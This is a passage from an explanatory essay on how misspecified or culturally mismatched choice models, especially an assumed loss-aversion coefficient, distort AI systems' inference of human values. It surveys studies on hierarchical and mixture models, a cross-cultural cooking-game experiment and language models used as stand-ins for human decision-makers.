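In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed only random errors. This gives some reason to build the direction of a regularity into the learner even when its size is uncertain, but little reason to do so when the direction itself may be wrong, as with a λ of 0.8.

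#### Tests with human players

Hong and colleagues ran some of the few experiments with human data. They first simulated short-sighted people in three small grid worlds, where a traveller could stop at a nearby reward or take a risky route to a larger one. The errors in the inferred values grew less than proportionally with the mismatch between the learner's model and the simulated behaviour. They then asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and had the learner infer the pad's location from their play. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play put the target in the wrong place. The learner's estimate steadily improved as the researchers made its model closer to how the players really behaved.

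This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers pooled all ten players into one model of human behaviour. They also treated that behaviour as fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that most earlier work does the same, although people who are new to a task keep improving.

#### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Designers could also try to learn from data how people choose. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to imitate how simulated people plan, then used the networks to infer what those people wanted. The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The researchers tested 12 types of simulated people, with and without random errors. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an ideal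 planner could earn using the inferred values.

| Simulated people | Network trained on perfect planners | Network trained on planners with random errors | Learned, with some rewards known | Learned, with no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 types | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Unbiased, with random errors | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Give in to temptation without foreseeing it | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% |
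| The same, with random errors | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% |

Learning the bias was better on average, but it still needed strong assumptions. In one version, the researchers gave the learner 7,000 examples with known rewards. In the other, they started the network as a near-perfect planner and let it adjust. Without that starting point, the average score fell to 3 per cent. The networks also planned imperfectly, so for people who really were perfect planners, the learned model with known rewards scored 87 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for an exact model.

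The first two columns of results are relevant to differences between populations, although Shah and colleagues did not design them for that purpose. In both, the network learned how one group plans and then interpreted the behaviour of another. A network trained on perfect planners scored 87 per cent on perfect planners, but only 9 per cent on planners who had the same goals and made random errors. A model that has learned its assumptions from data can therefore fail in a new population as badly as one whose designers specified them.

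#### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent projects have mostly tried to make the choice model more flexible. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes skipping the explicit choice model and training a system to infer values directly from behaviour, using examples in which the values are known. The system's assumptions about how people choose would then come from those examples. If they all came from people with a λ of 2, the system would probably learn to interpret everyone's refusals as if their λ were 2.

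*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. Earlier methods give less weight to ratings in situations where people tend to be biased. The paper argues that this also discounts the ratings of people who resisted the bias, and instead adjusts the weight according to the response. Suppose raters tend to favour confident answers even when those answers are wrong. A rating in favour of the hesitant answer would then keep its full weight. But if raters in another country have no such tendency, the same adjustment would discount their honest preference for a confident answer.

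Tung and colleagues did not test their robot learner with human users, and they leave this to future work. None of this recent work measures what happens when developers use a choice model from one country in another.

### Why more data do not correct the error

Extending these results to human populations is therefore an inference, but the day-off arithmetic makes it hard to avoid. Suppose that λ is typically 1 in some town, and an assistant assumes 2.25 for everyone. It will undervalue days off for every user whose λ is below 2.25, and by 56 per cent for a typical user. If 10,000 workers with a λ of 1 are each indifferent to the $90 coin toss, and the assistant sells a day for each of them at $60, they lose $30 each, or $300,000 in total.

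If the assistant assumed a λ of 1, it would still be wrong about many individuals. It would undervalue the day for someone with a λ of 0.8 and overvalue it for someone with a λ of 1.25. Because those errors go in both directions, they would not lower the price of everyone's time. If it assumed a λ of 2.25, nearly all the errors would favour the employer.

More answers from each worker would not help either. Suppose the gain one woman asks for is sometimes $60 and sometimes $120, with an average of $90 and a standard deviation of $30. After one answer, the assistant's estimate of the day's value is about $40, give or take $13. After a hundred answers, it is $40, give or take $1.30. The random error has almost disappeared, but the day is still worth $90 to her. Skalse and Abate (2022) describe the same outcome in general terms. With unlimited data, a learner with a wrong model settles on values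 that reproduce the observed behaviour exactly but may still be false.

This happens because λ is fixed. An assistant that could revise λ might discover the error from her cash bets, as in the voucher example, but not from more coin tosses for days off. Her choices in those tosses depend only on λ × v, whatever the odds. A λ of 2.25 with a day worth $40 gives the same product, 90, as a λ of 1 with a day worth $90, so her choices would be the same under either explanation.

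### How the error passes a test

Developers often check a model by hiding some of the data and testing whether the model can predict it. If all the data are coin tosses for days off, the assistant will pass this test even with the wrong λ. The test would have to include a different kind of choice, such as one between a bonus and a day off, to reveal the mistake.

Even that would fail if the developers tested the wrong people. Suppose they take a λ of 2.25 from a group of students and then test the assistant on similar students. For a student who has a λ of 2.25 and is indifferent to the coin toss, the day is worth $40, so the $60 sale is a good deal. Every student is satisfied, so the developers release the assistant to the public, many of whom have a λ of 1 or less. The gap between American students and other American adults suggests that this could happen within one country, or even one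 city.

The Lunar Lander experiment has a mild form of the same weakness. Hong and colleagues built their model of human play from ten people's demonstrations and tested it on the same people's play. They thank members of their own laboratory and Berkeley's wider AI research group for providing the demonstrations. The model may work just as well for players elsewhere, but the experiment could not have detected a difference.

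Users may not notice the problem either. The woman who lost $30 on her day off sees $60 in her account and has no reason to check the value the assistant assigned to the day. Her other choices may still reveal the problem. If she regularly accepts cash bets that someone with a λ of 2.25 would refuse, an assistant with a fixed λ has to record each acceptance as a mistake. If many people in a town chose as she does, they would seem unusually careless to the developers, who might then give their choices less weight even though the error was in the assumed λ.

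## Estimating the regularity for each population

A hierarchical model estimates a town's loss-aversion coefficient, λ, from the town's own choices and from data collected in other places. The data from other places help when the town has supplied only a few answers.

### Humanity, populations and people

The model works with the natural logarithm of λ, written ln λ, because opposite attitudes then lie equally far from neutral. A λ of 2 becomes 0.69, a λ of 0.5 becomes −0.69 and a λ of 1 becomes 0. The model has three levels:

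1. Humanity: the typical ln λ of each population comes from a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation τ.
2. Population: each person's ln λ comes from a bell curve around her population's typical value, with standard deviation σ.
3. Person: her choices depend on her λ, her values and her slips, as in any choice model.

The learner estimates m, τ, σ and each person's λ together. If the populations are alike, its estimate of τ falls towards 0 and it treats them as one population. If they are very different, its estimate of τ grows and each population's estimate depends mainly on that population's own data. Designers therefore don't have to decide in advance how universal loss aversion is, if they have data from enough populations to estimate τ.

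With few populations, they have to assume a τ, and the assumption matters a great deal. Suppose they set m to ln 2.25, or 0.81. A small sample from a new town suggests a λ of 1, so its ln λ is 0, with a standard error of 0.3. The estimate for the town is an average of the two figures, each weighted by its precision:

ln λ = (0.81/τ² + 0/0.3²) / (1/τ² + 1/0.3²)

If τ is 0.1, the prior has a weight of 100 and the data a weight of 11. The result is 0.73, which gives a λ of 2.07, so the town's own choices hardly affect the estimate. If τ is 0.6, the prior's weight falls to 2.8, the data's stays at 11, and λ is 1.18. Statisticians call this pull towards the centre shrinkage. The table also includes a larger sample, with about nine times as many people and a standard error of 0.1.

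| Assumed τ | Estimated λ, small sample | Estimated λ, larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same typical λ everywhere) | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.07 | 1.50 |
| 0.28 | 1.54 | 1.10 |
| 0.6 | 1.18 | 1.02 |

The difference in λ is large enough to change an assistant's decisions. A worker in this town is indifferent between taking and refusing a coin toss in which she either wins $90 or loses a day off. An assistant that assumes a λ of 2.07 values the day at $43 and sells it for $60, while one that assumes 1.18 values it at $76 and refuses that price.

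The 0.28 in the table is the standard deviation of ln λ across the eight countries listed earlier from l'Haridon and Vieider's experiment. It probably overstates the spread between their 30 student samples, because the eight include the highest and lowest values of λ. Whole populations may differ more than their students do, so a τ of 0.1 looks hard to defend, but the evidence is not enough to choose a particular larger value.

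Developers of chatbots have started to use similar models, though mostly with two levels instead of three. *PEBS* (2026) deals with people who rate a model's answers and use the rating scale differently, so that one rater's 8 is another's 5. Ordinary training pools all the ratings and ends up fitting an average rater who matches no actual person. The paper's remedy is to estimate each rater separately but shrink the estimates towards the group. How someone uses a scale is part of her choice rule, φ. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) instead applies the idea to values, θ. It writes each user's weights as

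w_user = w_shared + δ_user

where δ is her personal departure from the shared weights.

Neither formula has a level for countries or cultures. In the second, the "shared" weights are those shared among people in the dataset, and users who supply more comparisons have more influence on them. If most of the comparisons came from Americans, a user in Lagos would start from weights that mainly describe Americans.

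### When about half of people are loss tolerant

A bell curve centred on a λ of 2.25, with a σ of 0.6, puts only 9 per cent of people below 1, but about half of American adults were below 1. Moving the centre to 1 corrects the share, but it also makes neutral people the most common in the model, because a bell curve is highest at its centre.

Suppose that half of a town has a λ of about 0.5 and the other half has a λ of about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale within each half. A learner that used a single bell curve with the same overall mean and spread would start every new user at a λ of about 1. That curve would put 24 per cent of people between 0.8 and 1.25, but the real share would be about 1 per cent.

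A mixture model avoids this by using two bell curves and estimating how many people belong to each. Suppose people pick the better option for them nine times out of ten, and a new user accepts an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Her choice raises the probability that she is in the loss-tolerant half from 50 to 90 per cent, and accepting the same bet again raises it to 99 per cent.

These numbers are invented. Chapman and colleagues found many Americans far from 1 on both sides. One very wide curve could also produce that pattern, so designers should check whether this curve or a mixture better predicts choices that the learner has not seen. Mixtures are already used to model values. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists them among recent ways of adapting chatbots to individuals. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) groups a robot's users by their choices,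 not by demographic category. It pools the feedback within each group, then alternates between updating each group's values and reassigning users. With 30 users and 50 pieces of feedback from each, this gave more stable groups than modelling every user separately and grouping them afterwards.

### Learning generosity from a cooking game

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer values separately for two cultural groups. The team recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latino Americans as more collectivist, so the team expected the Latino participants to help more.

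Participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs make onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen. Each soup takes three onions and earns its chef ten points. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further to get them. The left chef can help by leaving an onion on a counter between them, though this leaves less time for making soup. Participants played three 60-second rounds, on the left in the first and third and on the right in the second. They did not know that the other chef was always a computer program.

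In the first round, Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered and White participants gave 0.14. The researchers then fitted one reward function to each group's first-round play. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, an onion in the other chef's hands was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's function and 0.08 in the White group's.

The researchers tested whether these values carried over to new situations. In six rearranged kitchens, the AI agent with the Latino group's values favoured sharing more than the other agent did. It also donated more often in a task where an agent with a regular income could give money to a poorer one. For that task, the researchers specified by hand that money should count the way onions had.

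The experiment shows that a learner can pick up a difference between groups and apply it elsewhere, but it is much weaker evidence about the groups themselves. The difference between them was statistically significant only in the first round. Men shared more than women, and that gap was about twice the one between the cultural groups. Men made up 48 per cent of the Latino participants and 22 per cent of the White ones, though the cultural difference remained after the researchers adjusted for gender, age and politics. Participants received a flat fee, so they lost points but no money when they gave away an onion. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might change if giving reduced participants' pay. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the agents' donations resemble those of either group.

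The method also attributes the whole difference in behaviour to values. If one group had more often suspected that the other chef was a program, its members would have shared less and the learner would have rated them as less altruistic. The researchers did not ask participants what they believed about the other chef. Recent experience also affected sharing. Participants whom the program had helped in the second round shared significantly more in the third, while those it had not helped shared about as much as before. A learner trained on the third round could therefore have inferred different values from the same people.

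Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, suggested in an article from the University of Washington (2025) that a company could tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. The experiment had no level for individual players, so a system built the same way would treat every member of a culture as its average member. It also had no level above the two groups. A hierarchical version would add both levels, which would let each player differ from the group average and would move the two groups' estimates closer together if the difference between them were mostly noise.

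### Language models as stand-ins for people

A designer who has no data on a population's choices could use a language model to predict them, but the predictions depend on whose behaviour the model has learned.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations). When the researchers asked GPT how an average person might describe themselves, it listed personal traits, as WEIRD people tend to do. People elsewhere more often mention family and social roles.

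Atari and colleagues think the likely cause is the training text, since billions of people are not online and English dominates online text. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) found that, of the models it tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to WEIRD values and the multilingual model BLOOM was furthest from them. All of these models are now old, and a model that agrees with people on a survey may not make the same choices they do.

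Training on actual choices should help. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, and called the result Centaur. They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted these participants' choices better than specialised models, including one based on prospect theory. It gave their actual choices a typical probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models.

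Part of that advantage may come from individual differences. Centaur predicts each choice from the participant's earlier ones, while each specialised model used the same parameters for everyone. A hierarchical version of prospect theory, with a separate λ for each person, would have been a stronger baseline. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data have a strong WEIRD bias and lack details such as age and economic status. The test participants came from the same experiments as the training participants, so we can't infer from the result how well Centaur would predict the choices of farmers in Ethiopia.

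#### Why a model's λ can be close to 1

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered nine chatbots choices between a certain sum and a 50/50 gamble between two outcomes, with stakes of up to £12. The fitted λs ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, well below 2.25 and fairly close to the 1.07 that Yechiam and Zeif found for people facing balanced bets. The models could therefore look like good stand-ins for people.

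The resemblance is misleading. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it paid more on average, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it paid less. They were mostly calculating averages, which produces a λ near 1, whereas many Americans with a low λ accept bets that lose money on average. Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to choose for themselves, not to predict what a user would choose, so their results don't rule out that the same models could predict people better if asked.

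A comparison with people supports the same conclusion. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 or more with picking the option with the higher average payoff. For people the correlation was 0.14, partly because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend not to pick that option. No leading model's choices correlated with people's at more than 0.42. Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to account for the difference, so models may imitate people less well as their reasoning improves.

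A model's λ also depends on the task. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues had five models and 120 people learn by trial and error which decks of cards paid best. In this task, four of the five models had a higher λ than the people. Li and colleagues warn against using such models in place of human participants.

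Telling a model whom to imitate does not reliably solve the problem. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models the age, gender, education, income and city of survey participants in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and asked the models to choose between lotteries as those people would. Both models chose more cautiously than the real participants. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, they did worse with instructions in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. The instructions told the models to weigh expected income carefully against potential risks, which may have encouraged caution. None of the lotteries involved losses, so the study does not test λ.

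*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) describes a more ambitious attempt that uses language-model agents to stand in for people from other cultures. Such agents are hard to test on famous cases. A model trained on the published results for the Hadza or the Machiguenga could reproduce them and still be unable to predict the behaviour of a neighbouring people whom no researcher has visited.

If designers use a model's guess at all, they could treat it as one weak piece of evidence. They would first compare the model's guesses with real choices in populations that have data, then use the typical error as the standard error for its guesses about other populations. That standard error would probably be too small, because populations with good data are also the ones covered most in models' training data.

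### Objections to group-level priors

One objection is that groups overlap too much for membership to reveal much about an individual. In the cooking game, group membership accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in first-round sharing. If sharing followed bell curves, a random Latino participant would have shared more than a random White one about 61 per cent of the time. Among students, country accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in λ, but learning a student's country narrows the prior's standard deviation by only 16 per cent.

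A hierarchical model allows for overlap through σ, the spread between people, and it moves to an individual estimate faster when σ is larger. Suppose a user has a λ of 0.8, σ is 0.6, and each cash bet she answers is as informative as a measurement of ln λ with a standard error of 1. On average, a learner that starts at 2.25 will reach 1.16 after five bets and 0.91 after 20. One that starts at 1 will reach 0.87 after five bets and 0.82 after 20, so the group prior matters most for new users. But if the designers had set σ to 0.1, the learner that started at 2.25 would still be at 1.89 after 20 bets.

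Stereotyping is a more serious worry, because accurate averages can still lead to unfair treatment. An assistant that predicted White users would be less generous might suggest that they donate less. Some would accept the suggestion without much thought, and the assistant would count their acceptance as evidence for its prediction. Oliveira and colleagues warn that a system that learns from a community may also learn its prejudices, and they propose filters on what the system learns and does.

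Designers can reduce the risk by using information closer to the cause of people's choices. If people refuse bets because their income is insecure, the learner should use income security, which varies within every ethnic group. Grouping users by their choices, as the robotics project does, also avoids ethnic labels, though the resulting groups may still correlate with ethnicity. The assistant should also avoid treating a choice it suggested as one the user made unprompted.

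A single prior that leaves out group information is not neutral either. If most of the data behind it are American, the designers are in effect applying a prior for Americans to the whole world without saying so. They could instead use priors that are explicitly about groups, or a very wide prior for everyone, though the wide prior would mean asking more questions or making more early mistakes.

When a population has few participants, shrinkage pulls its estimate towards the average of the populations with more data. This is sensible if the population resembles them, but it can hide the populations that differ most. Counting each population once when estimating m, however many people took part, helps. Some differences will still be missing from the model altogether. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* argues that a learner has to see a diverse enough set of users to discover the dimensions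 on which people differ. If nobody in the data refuses gifts to avoid a debt, as people do in Gnau villages, the learner may have no weight to adjust for a user who does.

Finally, populations change. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system that fits a personal reward model to each of many raters at one point in time and includes a later stage for adapting this "jury". A hierarchical model can account for change by giving older data less weight. If a population's typical ln λ drifts with a standard deviation of 0.1 a year, independently each year, an initial standard error of 0.1 grows to 0.3 after eight years, which makes the estimate no more precise than the one from the new town's small sample.

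Asking people directly can avoid several of these problems. The assistant could ask the worker what price she would accept for her day off. She may name a high figure because she expects to bargain, so her answer needs interpreting too. But its errors differ from those in her response to a bet, so the assistant can learn more from both than from either alone. If she is indifferent to the $90 coin toss and would also sell the day for $90, her λ is probably close to 1. If she would instead sell it for $40, her λ is about 2.25. The assistant can estimate this without knowing where she lives.
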